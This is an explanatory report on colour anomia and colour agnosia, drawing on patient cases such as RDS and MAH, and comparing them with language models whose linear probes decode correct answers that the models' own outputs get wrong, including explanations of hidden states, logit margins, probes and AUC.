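# Intact colour matching, impaired colour naming, and what linear probes show about an AI model's knowledge

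## What matching, naming and probing each measure

Colour anomia and colour agnosia are rare disorders in which a person can tell colours apart but cannot name them. In colour anomia, the link between a seen colour and its name fails. In colour agnosia, the person also cannot recognise colours or sort different shades into kinds such as blues and greens. Researchers have found a pattern that looks similar in language models, where a model gives a wrong answer but a simple classifier, trained on the numbers the model computes along the way, gives the right one.

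*Colour agnosia impairs the recognition of natural but not of non-natural scenes* (Nijboer, van der Smagt and colleagues, 2007) describes a man who scores normally on two standard colour vision tests but cannot pick out the coloured token that fits a spoken colour name. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a small language model that answers YES whenever it has to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, while a classifier trained on its internal states tells valid conclusions from invalid ones about nine times in ten. Whether either case shows intact knowledge that just can't be expressed depends on what each test measures, and the tests differ a good deal.

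### From wavelength to name

The human retina has three types of cone, most sensitive to light of about 430, 530 and 560 nanometres. Their ranges overlap so much that one type's response alone does not identify the wavelength. As Bartolomeo (2021) explains in the review *Color Vision Deficits*, the visual system therefore uses sums and differences of the responses: long plus medium for brightness, long minus medium for red against green, and short minus the sum of the other two. These make up the wavelength signal, which changes with the lighting as well as the surface.

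Regions towards the back of the brain's underside turn that signal into hue, which stays fairly stable when the light changes, so a poppy looks the same red at sunrise and at noon. In Bartolomeo's account, regions further forward group the continuous range of hues into categories. Links to the language areas, usually in the left hemisphere, attach a name. The regions furthest forward store the usual colours of objects, such as yellow for bananas.

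The order is a useful guide, though parts of it are disputed. Some evidence for separating hue from category comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what things and words mean. In *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming*, patients with the disease could still discriminate similar colours but had trouble grouping different shades into categories. Their perception of colours between red, green and blue had also declined, so the separation was incomplete. There is a longer-running dispute over whether adults need names to have categories. A stroke patient known as RDS can sort colours he cannot name, which is evidence that they do not.

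Knowledge of object colours is largely separate from the steps that lead from seeing a colour to naming it. In *When Colours split from Objects*, Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues distinguish verbal colour knowledge, an association between two words such as "strawberry" and "red", from visual colour knowledge, a stored picture of how a strawberry looks. A person can answer "what colour is a strawberry?" with eyes shut, so a correct answer doesn't show whether seeing a red patch would bring the word "red" to mind.

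### What the colour tests tax

Each test requires every stage up to a certain point, so failing one test does not by itself show which stage is faulty. Passing one test but failing another that requires one more stage is useful evidence, because it points to that extra stage.

| Test | What the person does | Furthest stage needed | Colour name involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishihara plates | Reads a number formed by coloured dots | Hue, red against green only | No |
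| Farnsworth-Munsell 100-hue test | Arranges squares into a smooth gradient | Hue, in fine steps | No |
| Hue matching | Judges whether two patches have the same colour | Hue | No |
| Colour categorisation | Groups different shades as the same kind of colour | Category | No |
| Naming | Says the name of a patch | Name, which the person must find | Yes |
| Pointing to a named colour | Picks the patch that fits a spoken name | Name, which the examiner supplies | Yes |
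| Object-colour questions | Says what colour a banana is, or whether a pictured one looks right | Object knowledge | Only in the spoken version |

The Ishihara test screens for red–green colour blindness and can miss a weakness confined to blues and yellows. People whose experience of colour is badly damaged can also pass it. In a meta-analysis that Bartolomeo cites, up to 29% of patients with cerebral achromatopsia, a loss of colour perception caused by brain damage, read the test plates normally. He suggests that such patients may still detect local contrasts between colours without forming an overall picture of surface colour.

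The Farnsworth-Munsell test is finer-grained. In the version that Smith and Susilo (2021) describe in *Normal colour perception in developmental prosopagnosia*, a study of people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces, the person drags 85 squares of equal brightness, arranged in four rows, into order between two fixed ends. Each square is numbered by its correct position. Its error score is the sum of the differences between its number and those of its two neighbours, minus 2, so a square in a perfect row scores zero. If someone swaps squares 6 and 7 in an otherwise perfect row, squares 5, 6, 7 and 8 each score 1, for a total of 4.

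Nijboer and colleagues give 30 to 100 as the normal range of scores, about what 8 to 25 isolated swaps would produce. The upper limit rises with age. *Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming* (Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues, 2019), the main study of RDS, used a cut-off of 161 for a man in his fifties. A "normal" score therefore means that a person's hue discrimination is within the usual range for their age, though they may still have a small loss.

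Hue matching is simpler to give. In the Holmgren test, the person picks out skeins of wool of the same hue. A patient whom Heinrich Lissauer described in 1890 did this at once and could tell apart subtle shades of grey, green and yellow, yet according to Bartolomeo he called even a deep blue a "real blood color". He could match the wools by comparing the two in front of him, without needing a name, a category or a memory of blood.

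Naming and pointing both need the link between colour and word, but use it in opposite directions. A person naming a patch must find the word unaided, whereas a person pointing hears the word and picks the colour from a fixed set of patches, so some right answers will come from guessing. *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia* reports on a woman with trouble naming what she sees. She scored 17 out of 30 for naming colour patches, then pointed correctly on all five trials when the examiner said the name and offered five patches. Five trials are few, but guessing would produce that result only about once in 3,000 attempts. Her difficulty therefore lay at least partly in finding the word. Someone who also fails at pointing has a problem beyond finding the word, since the examiner has already supplied it.

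Neither naming nor pointing separates colour anomia from colour agnosia, because people with either condition can fail both. Colour categorisation separates them better. RDS largely passes it, while MAH, the man with normal vision scores from the opening, does not. Bartolomeo uses "colour agnosia" for the loss of knowledge about which objects have which colours, and allows that such a patient may name a blue card correctly. This report uses the term as *Covert colour processing in colour agnosia* (Nijboer, van Zandvoort and de Haan, 2006) does, for people who can match patches by hue but cannot identify or categorise colours.

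### Hidden states and output scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), the experimenter ran 85 prompts through this model and kept the hidden states at the last token of each prompt, just before the model begins its answer. This gave 35 hidden states per prompt, one from each layer and one from the input to the first layer.

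After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token and the choice is between YES and NO, its answer depends only on the logit margin, which is the YES score minus the NO score. The model answers YES when the margin is above zero and NO when it is below zero.

Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, so the margin is one too. Villuri and colleagues write it as m = u·h, where h is that hidden state and u is the difference between the YES weights and the NO weights. The dot means multiplying each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adding up the results. The model's forced choice is therefore itself a weighted sum with a cut-off at zero.

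### Linear probes and AUC

A linear probe has the same form, but a researcher chooses the weights. It computes w·h + b, where h is a hidden state from a layer the researcher picks, w is a list of weights and b is a constant that shifts the cut-off. If the total is above zero, the probe predicts "true", and otherwise "false". For a hidden state of only three numbers, (2, −1, 3), with weights (0.5, 1, 1) and b = −2, the weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. Adding b gives 1, so the prediction is "true". Many probes also pass the total through a curve that turns it into a probability, here about 0.73. When there are more than two possible answers, the probe computes one such total per answer (Zhang and McCoy, 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*).

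To fit the probe, the researcher runs the model on statements already labelled true or false, stores the hidden states, and adjusts w and b until the probe's predictions match the labels as closely as possible. This does not change the model. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses a cruder method, setting w to the average hidden state of successful attempts at a task minus the average of failed ones.

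*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives the usual reason for keeping the formula simple: a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy through complicated boundaries that match no single direction in the model's states. A linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary separates the two groups. It could therefore miss information that the model holds in a more complicated form, even if the model's later layers can use it.

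A probe's success on its training examples proves very little. With 85 prompts and 2,560 weights, some setting of the weights will almost always fit any labelling, even a random one. So the probe has to be scored on examples not used to fit it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) used 70% of each dataset for training and the other 30% for testing.

A random split can still inflate the probe's test score if the test set contains near-copies of training examples. Villuri and colleagues wrote out 30 patterns of argument in 20 subject areas each, and tested the probe on a whole pattern that was excluded from training. They also chose the layer using only the training patterns. This matters because reporting the best test score across all layers would mean using the test set to choose the layer.

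The most common measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

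AUC ignores the cut-off, so the same scores can give a high AUC and an accuracy of 50%. This is its most important property for the comparison with colour naming. Adding 10 to all four scores doesn't change their ranking, so the AUC is still 0.75. But every score is now above zero, so a system that answers YES to any score above zero will answer YES all four times and be right twice.

### Decodable, used, usable, reportable

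"The model knows the answer" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

- Information is *decodable* if an outside classifier can recover it from the hidden states. A forester can read a tree's age from its rings, though the count plays no part in how the tree grows.
- It is *used* if it makes a difference to what the system does. A cyclist starting a right turn first steers very slightly left, guided by a sense of balance that few riders could describe.
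- It is *usable* if the system can draw on it for a task without an outside classifier supplying the answer. A touch typist can type a word she has never seen before, because she can draw on the positions of the keys for any text.
- It is *reportable* if the system expresses it correctly in its own answer when asked. Most people can tell a caller their own telephone number. Many typists cannot say which letter sits to the right of G.

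Villuri and colleagues say that a model "knows" something to the degree that a linear observer can predict it from the hidden state, which is decodability in the terms above. They also draw on a mathematical theory of "usable information", in which the user is an observer with limited computing power, so a probe would count as a user. In this report, the user has to be the system itself.

A probe can decode information that the model does not use. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated three kinds of reasoning problem with 100% accuracy. The format of the problems explained the whole result, and causal experiments found no link between the separation and how the model reasoned, so the accuracy was not evidence that the model represents each kind of reasoning separately. Information can also be used automatically but not explicitly. MAH could not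 make explicit use of colour, but his results on indirect tasks given by Nijboer and colleagues suggested that he processed it automatically.

Intact matching with impaired naming is a single dissociation, in which one person does well on one task and badly on another. A double dissociation also needs a case with the reverse pattern. People with cerebral achromatopsia who can still name colours may be examples, although Bartolomeo notes that some of them may have worked out the name from the shape of a familiar object. The model's case is further complicated because MAH does both tasks himself, whereas the model only answers, and a classifier that someone else has trained does the other task.

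Suppose a linear probe recovers the correct answer from a model's hidden states when the model's output is wrong. The answer is decodable, but the model has not reported it on that occasion. Does the fact that some people can match colours but not name them give any reason to think the model can use the answer, or does it count against drawing that conclusion?

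## Colour anomia: colours sorted but not named

RDS, a stroke patient, can sort colours he often cannot name. His case is the best evidence from colour anomia that a person can use information without being able to report it. He used to work with colours every day as a manager and car-paint expert at an insurance company in France. In February 2014, a stroke damaged the back of his left hemisphere. He lost the right half of his visual field, could no longer read, struggled to name the colours he saw, and had to retire.

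### His colour vision and his colour words

Six months after the stroke, RDS read the Ishihara plates without difficulty. His error score on the Farnsworth-Munsell test was 187, above the cut-off of 161 for his age. The difference is equivalent to six or seven isolated swaps. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues later used a more sensitive test, which measures the faintest tint a person can detect. His red–green threshold was normal at 2.38 units, but his yellow–blue threshold of 6.97 indicated a weakness.

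RDS had noticed no change in how colours looked after the stroke, and the researchers suspect that his long-standing diabetes caused the weakness. All the chromatic colours (those other than black, white and grey) in their experiments were well above his thresholds, and he could always tell them from the grey background. Telling blue from grey is easier than telling blue from purple, so the weakness may still have lowered his scores by a few points. But it would have lowered them in sorting as well as in naming, so it is a poor explanation for why he sorts colours much better than he names them.

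He could also still recall colour words. In one minute he listed 13, including indigo and anthracite, compared with a published average of about 10. Asked for the usual colours of 20 objects that the examiner named aloud, he got 16 right, somewhat below the norm of about 19. He thought pumpkins were brown and strawberries pink. His trouble with naming other things had cleared up by about three years after the stroke, when he named all 80 pictures of objects in a test.

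Bartolomeo divides colour anomia into two subtypes. Some patients cannot retrieve colour names even when no colour is in view. Others can recall the names and say that bananas are yellow, but cannot name a colour they are looking at. RDS belongs to the second group. Bartolomeo and Miceli (2023), in *Object Color Agnosia*, call this second subtype "optic aphasia for colors".

Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues showed him 34 patches of colours that healthy people name consistently, three times each, with no time limit. He named the eight black, white and grey patches correctly 83% of the time, against 98% for 12 matched controls. For the 26 chromatic patches he was right 34% of the time, against 93% for the controls. Random guessing among the eight chromatic names in the experiment would be right about 13% of the time, so the stroke had badly weakened the link between colour and name without destroying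 it. He had less trouble with vivid colours than with dull ones.

### Sorting without names

The sorting task used two discs, one above the other, each split in half. One disc contained two shades from the same colour category, such as two blues, and the other contained colours from two categories, such as brown and red. RDS pressed a key to pick the disc whose halves belonged to the same category. In a second task, which tested name comprehension, he saw the same displays but heard a colour name and picked the disc containing that colour. Guessing would give 50% correct on either task.

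When both discs contained chromatic colours, RDS scored 80% on sorting and 76% on name comprehension, while 17 matched controls scored 90% and 99%. His two scores are only four points apart, so the evidence for a difference depends on the controls, who found sorting harder. If we roughly correct for guessing by assuming that people either know the answer or guess at random between two options, RDS knew the answer on 60% of the sorting displays and the controls knew it on 80%. For name comprehension, the figures are 52% for him and 98% for them.

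His sorting was still slightly worse than that of the matched controls (p = 0.047), though within the 71% to 100% range of 39 younger volunteers, so it is better described as "largely spared" than "intact". When one of the discs contained only black, white or grey, he did as well as the controls on both tasks.

He might have passed the sorting task without using categories, by choosing the disc whose halves looked more alike. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues tried to prevent this by using shades as far apart as possible for the same-category discs, and colours as close together as possible for the mixed discs, provided that healthy people agreed on their names. Two of the greens were 81 units apart on a standard scale of colour difference, while one green and yellow pair was only 35 apart, so anyone relying on similarity would get that comparison wrong.

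The control was imperfect, because the average hue difference across all the pairs was 32 units within a category and 41 between categories. The researchers found no significant difference and described the evidence for equality as strong. But their Bayes factor of 0.47 is weaker evidence than that, since it means the data were only about twice as likely if the two kinds of pair did not differ as if they did. RDS could therefore have got a few answers right by judging similarity, though it is hard to see how he could have got most of them that way.

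He might also have named the colours silently and sorted them by name. If so, he should have sorted correctly the same displays on which he could match a spoken name to a disc. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a correct answer change with another fact about the trial. Getting the name right multiplied his odds of sorting correctly by about 0.9, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Predicting naming from sorting gave the same result. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2, so a modest link remains possible.

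The same analysis provides a better argument against silent naming. RDS could name black, white and grey fairly well, so if he had been sorting by name, a display containing one of them should have been easier to sort. Including one of these colours multiplied his odds of success by about 10 on the name task but only by about 1.5 on the sorting task, which was again indistinguishable from no effect.

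In *Disconnexion Syndromes in Animals and Man* (1965), the neurologist Norman Geschwind described an earlier patient who matched and sorted colours correctly but consistently failed to name them. Once, the examiners showed him a red chip, told him it was red, and asked him to pick out all the red ones. He worked slowly through the pile and chose the reds along with every chip of one shade of green, which he called "a different shade of red". He could then separate the two colours, and when he saw a chip of another green, he put it with the greens at once. Geschwind concluded that the man had chosen the wrong chips because he was naming each one to himself and getting some of the names wrong. Unlike the two-disc task, the request had encouraged him to use words.

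RDS learned his colour names decades before the stroke, so his case doesn't show whether people need names to acquire categories. Bartolomeo allows that names may speed up sorting and help people learn categories. Results from other patients form what *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming* calls a "somewhat mixed picture". But one well-tested case is enough to show that an adult can go on sorting colours after losing reliable access to their names.

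### Where the link breaks

Geschwind and Michael Fusillo explained colour anomia as a disconnection between the hemispheres. After damage to the left visual cortex, the person sees only with the right visual cortex. The language areas are on the left, and the shortest route to them runs through the splenium, the rear end of the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. If the splenium is damaged too, colour information cannot reach the language areas. The person can still name objects because the sight of a hammer, for example, also calls up how a hammer feels, and those associations can cross through a part of the bundle further forward.

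On this account, a patient's sincere report of how a colour looks may be poor evidence of what the patient can do with it. When the examiners told Geschwind's patient that something was red and not grey, he replied that it looked grey to him, and added that "maybe it's a reddish-grey". Geschwind thought this reply was a guess produced by speech areas that had no access to the colour, while the right hemisphere perceived it normally.

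Antonio and Hanna Damasio attributed colour anomia to damage within the left hemisphere itself. Their study of 16 people who had lost the ability to read, *The anatomic basis of pure alexia* (1983), included six with colour anomia. The damage associated with it was on the inner side of the left hemisphere, where the occipital and temporal lobes meet. On their account, colour information can reach the left hemisphere by the forward route, but the stroke has destroyed a hub there that links colours to names.

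RDS had damage to his left visual cortex, his splenium and the colour regions on the left, so its location fits both accounts. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues therefore scanned the brain activity of RDS and 14 controls while they looked at pictures. In RDS, faces and tools activated both hemispheres, so visual information was evidently crossing between them despite the damaged splenium, most likely through fibres further forward. Colour, however, activated only the right hemisphere.

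A second scan, taken at rest, measured which regions rose and fell in activity together. Activity in RDS's right-hemisphere colour regions was still correlated with activity in large parts of the left hemisphere. Its correlation with the front of the left temporal lobe, which is connected to the language network, was weaker than in controls. The researchers concluded that information could cross between the hemispheres but that RDS had no left colour region to pass it on to language, so they favoured the hub explanation.

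The evidence leans towards the hub account but doesn't rule out disconnection. Drawings of houses also activated only his right hemisphere, yet the researchers report no special trouble with naming buildings, so one-sided activity may not be enough to prevent naming. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues cite a case of colour anomia with no damage to the splenium, which also favours the hub. Kasahata, Kawamura and colleagues (1999), in *Disturbance of color naming, alexia of left visual field*, traced a 68-year-old woman's trouble with colour names to a tumour in the splenium, which favours disconnection. Damage to either the hub or the splenium may be enough to cause colour anomia. In both accounts, the brain processes colour normally until it has to link the colour to a word.

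### Reaching a name through an object

When shown a coloured patch, RDS typically hesitated and then reasoned his way to an answer: "this is the color of blood; it must be red". For blue, he thought of the sky. He never did this with black, white or grey. Because the direct link from colour to name was unreliable, he used the patch to recall an object, and then the object to recall the colour word. He may have found some of his correct names this way, so even his 34% could overstate how well the direct link worked. Prompts may let language models take a similar indirect route.

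The route depends on connecting a bare colour patch with an object, which RDS also did badly. In a follow-up study, Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues asked him and 11 controls yes-or-no questions about colours, names and 80 pictures of objects. The table shows how often they answered correctly when the right answer was yes.

| Question | RDS | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Is this coloured object its usual colour? | 91% | 98% |
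| Is this patch the usual colour of this grey object? | 31% | 86% |
| Does the spoken name fit this patch? | 42% | 99% |
| Does the spoken name fit this normally coloured object? | 39% | 97% |
| Does the spoken name fit the usual colour of this grey object? | 76% | 95% |

He could tell that a strawberry was the right colour, but when he saw a grey strawberry beside a red patch, he usually denied that they went together. He had no difficulty matching textures to shapes, so the cause was probably not a general difficulty with taking in two things at once, although the texture task had a comparison group of only five people and could have missed a small problem. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues suggest that he stored object and colour as a single picture, and that colour words normally help people to separate the two. Geschwind's patient is a counterexample to any strict version of this idea,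 because he correctly matched colours to pictures of objects but could not name the colours.

The strangest result is in the last two rows of the table, where RDS did almost twice as well when the object was grey as when its colour was visible. With a grey banana, he could recognise the banana and remember that bananas are yellow, without having to name any colour he saw. The same knowledge would have given him the answer for a yellow banana, but he seems not to have used it. A person can evidently have a way to reach an answer and not use it because of how the question is presented.

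His low scores also reflect a strong tendency to say no. In the patch condition, he said yes on 21 of the 50 trials where the name fitted and on only one of the 50 where it didn't, so when he accepted a name he was nearly always right. The link between colour and name carried more information than a score of 42% suggests, but his very strict cut-off for saying yes hid it. The same can happen with a language model's YES-or-NO answers.

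### When hearing the name is enough

The impairment in colour naming can be milder. AA, the woman in *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia*, was 81 and had had a stroke in the same artery as RDS. She scored 17 out of 30 for naming colours but pointed correctly to all five colours named to her. She named 12 of 25 objects by sight and 22 of the same 25 by touch, so she knew most of the words but had trouble retrieving them when she saw the objects. On the ten patches of the colour naming test she made five errors, repeating an earlier answer three times and giving the name of another colour twice. Yet she gave the usual colours of all 40 objects shown to her in black and white.

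When someone else supplied the name, RDS still made many mistakes, but AA made none in her five trials. Her clinicians suggest that what she sees activates its meaning in the right hemisphere, but that only weak activation reaches the language areas on the left. This may be too weak to select one word from the alternatives. Hearing the word adds enough activation for her to select the right patch. On this explanation, a patient can fail to produce a name while still receiving the information needed to recognise the correct one.

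AA's case adds less evidence about categories. She sorted 32 pictures into animals, vegetables and tools without a mistake, but the examiner had given her the category names, and she did not do a colour-sorting task.

The claim that a person can use a colour category without being able to name it therefore rests mainly on RDS, and more on his key presses than on his scans. Activity in his right-hemisphere colour regions shows that his brain responds to colour, but not that he can group two blues together, which MAH largely cannot do despite normal vision scores. RDS chose the correct disc himself on four displays out of five, without anyone decoding the answer from his brain activity. He could name those same colours only about a third of the time, so the category is usable by him but often not reportable, in the terms set out earlier.

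## Colour agnosia: colours matched but not sorted or named

MAH, the man with colour agnosia, fails one stage earlier than RDS. He can tell two hues apart, but he has trouble seeing two different blues as the same kind of colour, and he can't name either. Nobody has shown that MAH has colour categories, so we can infer little from his good results on hue tests about what else he can do with colour.

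### What MAH can and cannot do

MAH came to the researchers' attention after a stroke in the right half of his cerebellum, a part of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Two years later, Nijboer and colleagues found him above average for his age and education in reasoning, memory, language and visual perception. But he got none of the 21 items right on the Token Test, which checks whether a person understands spoken instructions by asking them to pick out coloured tokens. He also couldn't name the primary colours on a monitor.

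| Test | What it measures | MAH | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishihara plates | Telling red from green | 25 | Maximum 25 |
| Farnsworth-Munsell 100-hue test | Telling similar hues apart | 44 errors | Normal range 30 to 100 |
| Odd one out, colour | Smallest colour difference he can see | 2.16 | Controls' average 1.28 |
| Odd one out, brightness | Smallest brightness difference he can see | 0.46 | Controls' average 1.10 |
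| Boston Naming Task | Naming objects | 180 | Maximum 180 |
| Token Test | Picking tokens by spoken colour | 0 | Maximum 21 |
| Proper colour of objects | Judging whether an object has its usual colour | Chance level | |

MAH's perfect score for naming objects rules out a general difficulty with finding words. Poor hue discrimination is also unlikely to explain his zero on the Token Test or his trouble sorting colours. His 44 errors on the Farnsworth-Munsell test are equivalent to 11 isolated swaps, whereas RDS scored 187 and still sorted colours fairly well, and better than MAH.

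Nijboer and colleagues describe him as impaired at categorising colours by hue, but they don't report a score for this alongside the others, so it is hard to say how badly he sorts, and there is no figure to compare with RDS's 80%. Sorting tests also depend on the person understanding what "the same kind of colour" means. Someone who has never grouped colours might reasonably say that two blues are different.

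MAH's trouble with object colours is clearer. When he had to decide whether a picture showed an object in its proper colour (a blue tomato would be wrong), he did no better than chance. The task requires no colour names, and RDS accepted 91% of correctly coloured objects. MAH would therefore also count as agnosic by Bartolomeo and Miceli's definition, which is based on object colours.

MAH says he has always had this problem. His brain scan is consistent with that, because it showed no damage to the occipito-temporal cortex, towards the back and underside of the brain. According to Bartolomeo, colour agnosia that begins in adulthood usually follows damage to the left side of this region.

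Nijboer, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of candidate genes for developmental colour agnosia*, report that members of his family across three generations have difficulty naming and recognising colours. The affected members can match colours of equal brightness, so they aren't relying on brightness alone. But they can't name colours, point to a colour the examiner names, or group hues into broad categories.

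The way the condition passes down the family suggests that one altered copy of a single gene is enough to cause it. The researchers analysed the DNA of three affected relatives, aged 78, 51 and 13, and three unaffected ones. They found 11 rare variants that all three affected people had and the other three lacked, but could not tell which of them, if any, was responsible. No second family has been found. Since people with the condition have no reason to see a doctor about it, nobody knows how rare it is.

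If the problem is lifelong, MAH's colour categories probably never formed in the usual way. It makes sense to ask which of RDS's categories survived the stroke. But MAH would never have had normal colour knowledge, so there is less reason to suppose that MAH has a complete set of categories and cannot access them.

In daily life, MAH may compare an object with something whose colour he already knows, such as grass or the shirt he is wearing. He also judges brightness very well, and often identifies light colours as yellow or pink and dark ones as red or blue. Comparing an object with grass lets him name a matching hue, because he can learn "grass is green" as a fact about words. RDS reached the word "red" in a similar way by thinking of blood, but RDS could call the object to mind when he saw the patch. MAH's method works best when a suitable sample is at hand, and it helps less with a green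 that looks quite different from grass.

### Effects he cannot put to use

People who cannot recognise faces or objects sometimes respond to them in ways they can't explain or control. In their 2006 study of covert processing, Nijboer and colleagues looked for similar responses to colour in MAH. They gave him two computer tasks that did not require him to identify a colour.

One was a colour priming task. In such tasks, the person sees a colour and then quickly decides whether a string of letters is a real word. Seeing yellow might speed up the decision for "banana", for example, if it automatically brings bananas to mind. The person can answer correctly without attending to the colour, so a difference in speed suggests that the colour has activated some of its associations anyway.

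The other was a reversed Stroop task. In the ordinary Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed colour word, and they slow down when the two conflict, as when "red" appears in green ink. MAH can't name ink colours, so the ordinary task wouldn't work. In the reversed task, the person responds to the word and ignores the ink. If green ink still slows the response to "red", the person must have processed the ink colour far enough for it to conflict with the word.

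The results suggested that MAH processed colour automatically, which is good evidence against a complete break after the hue stage. Some colour information seems to reach words or their meanings.

The conflict between a colour and a mismatched colour word is weaker evidence that MAH has colour categories. A vivid red might conflict with the word "green" because he has often heard the word "red" while seeing that red. He could have that association without treating a dark red and a pale red as the same kind of colour.

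*Transitions between color categories mapped with a reverse Stroop task* measured the effect for inks that changed gradually from red to yellow, green, blue and back to red. The size of the effect reliably indicated how closely the ink resembled the colour the word named. If MAH's results across such a series followed the same curve as other people's, that would be much better evidence for a hidden category than a conflict between one typical red and one typical green.

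Indirect tests don't always find covert effects of colour. Some researchers had compared cerebral achromatopsia to blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they cannot see. In *Cortical Color Blindness is Not "Blindsight for Color"*, Heywood, Kentridge and Cowey (1998) used reaction times to look for covert effects of colour in a patient with achromatopsia and found none. The contrast with MAH makes sense if colour has to be processed at the hue stage before it can affect how a person handles words, but the two people did different tasks.

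### A task that colour should have made easier

The scene experiment by Nijboer and colleagues tested whether colour would help MAH recognise places. Colour is a good clue to a desert or a forest, but a poor one to a room or a market, which can be almost any colour.

The researchers used ten pictures each of coasts, forests, deserts, rooms, cities and markets. They showed every picture in six formats, making 360 images in all:

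- normal colour
- reversed colour, with blue and yellow swapped and red and green swapped
- greyscale
- greyscale with light and dark reversed
- plain black and white, which removes much of the texture
- upside down

MAH, then 44, and 16 controls named the type of scene aloud as quickly as they could. They had seen the six possible answers beforehand, each with an example.

The reversed greyscale pictures addressed a flaw in earlier experiments. Reversing a picture's colours also reverses its light and dark areas, so either change could explain why people slow down. The controls were equally fast with ordinary and reversed greyscale pictures, which makes colour the more likely cause.

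Controls recognised natural scenes fastest in their normal colours, and reversed colours slowed them considerably. For rooms, cities and markets, reversing the colours made no reliable difference. (Removing colour altogether did slow the controls a little on these scenes too, so even the wrong colours may be of some help in picking out objects.)

MAH misnamed fewer than 1% of the images, but his speed on natural scenes did not differ reliably between the six formats. He was not measurably faster with a forest in normal colours than with one in red. His results differed from the controls' for reversed colour (p < 0.001) and, with weaker evidence, for greyscale (p < 0.05).

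Nijboer and colleagues concluded that colour helps people recognise things through learned associations between scenes and colours, which MAH had never acquired. Wurm and colleagues (1993) had concluded that colour helps mainly at an early, sensory stage, because in their experiments it sped up recognition of pictured foods, but no more for foods with a distinctive colour than for others. If that were the whole explanation, colour should have helped MAH too, because his early colour processing is good.

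MAH was slower than the controls on every type of scene. Nijboer and colleagues say in their discussion that his performance on rooms, cities and markets was within the normal range, but this is true only of how his performance varied across formats. His age may explain part of the gap in speed, since 12 of the 16 controls were students.

MAH's particular trouble with natural scenes, even in greyscale, is harder to explain, because the controls had no colour to help them either. The researchers suggest that he was slow because his internal representation of colour is poor and natural scenes have complicated shapes and textures. That may be right, but missing the benefit of colour cannot by itself make someone slow to recognise a grey picture. The main finding doesn't depend on why he was slow, because it comes from comparing his own times across formats.

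Another patient, DF, shows roughly the opposite pattern. DF has great difficulty recognising shapes but can use colour and texture, and was much slower to identify rooms, cities and markets than natural scenes. So MAH was probably not slow with forests and deserts just because such pictures are harder for anyone with a visual recognition problem.

The scene task also tests colour indirectly, because it doesn't ask about the colours, yet colour affected MAH's responses to words but not to scenes. He may have learned links between colours and words from a lifetime of hearing people use the words, without learning which colours go with which landscapes. Or the links may be weak in general, and the scene task too coarse to detect them. He saw only 30 pictures for each combination of format and scene type (natural or man-made), so the task could have missed a small benefit.

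In *Covert processing of visual form*, Kentridge, Heywood and Milner (2004) showed DF coloured capital letters such as R and G. The letters did not affect how DF named the colours, but the colours did affect DF's guesses about the letters. One indirect test can therefore miss covert processing that another detects, and detecting it does not show that the information is available for every purpose.

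MAH can use hue information to match colours, and it also influences his responses to words. But it gave him no measurable help in recognising a forest, and it doesn't let him say whether a tomato is the right colour. So it makes little sense to call information "usable" without saying what for. His covert results suggest that hue gives him some automatic access to meanings and perhaps to names, but they don't show that he has a normal colour category and merely lacks the word for it.

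### How intact is his perception?

Even the claim that MAH's colour perception is intact needs some qualification. In the odd-one-out tasks, he saw three stimuli at once and had to pick the one that differed, while the researchers adjusted the difference to find the smallest he could reliably detect. His threshold for colour was 2.16, against a control average of 1.28 (standard deviation 0.78). That is within the normal range, but if scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in eight would do worse. For brightness, he did better than about 98% of people would.

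A later study, *Detecting gradual visual changes in colour and brightness agnosia* (Nijboer, Te Pas and van der Smagt, 2011), found a larger problem in a patient with colour agnosia, presumably MAH. It also tested a patient with brightness agnosia. Both patients had average or better scores on several tests of basic colour and brightness perception. But when they had to detect gradual changes over time, the patient with colour agnosia was much slower than normal with colour and had no such trouble with brightness. The patient with brightness agnosia showed the reverse.

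These results form a double dissociation, so a general slowness in noticing change cannot explain them. They also reveal a limit of the standard tests. To notice a gradual change, a person has to compare what is there now with what was there a moment ago. Hue matching and the Farnsworth-Munsell test don't require this, because the colours do not change and the person can look back and forth between them.

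Nijboer and colleagues suggest that this difficulty may be related to agnosia and may even underlie it. A person whose perception of colour over time is poor could find it hard to learn that a leaf is green in both sun and shade, and might never form colour categories properly. On that account, the fault begins in a part of perception that hue matching doesn't measure.

The cause could also run the other way. Someone with normal categories may notice a slow change when blue turns into green, because the patch has become a different kind of colour. A person without those categories would lack that cue and might respond later even with perfect perception. With one patient of each kind, the study cannot separate these explanations. Either way, MAH's normal scores show that he can compare colours in front of him, but not how well he follows a colour as it changes.

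### Grouping in semantic dementia

Rogers, Graham and Patterson (2015), in *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming*, cite earlier patients besides MAH who could tell colours apart but could not name them or sort them normally. Their own study compared discrimination and grouping directly in people with semantic dementia.

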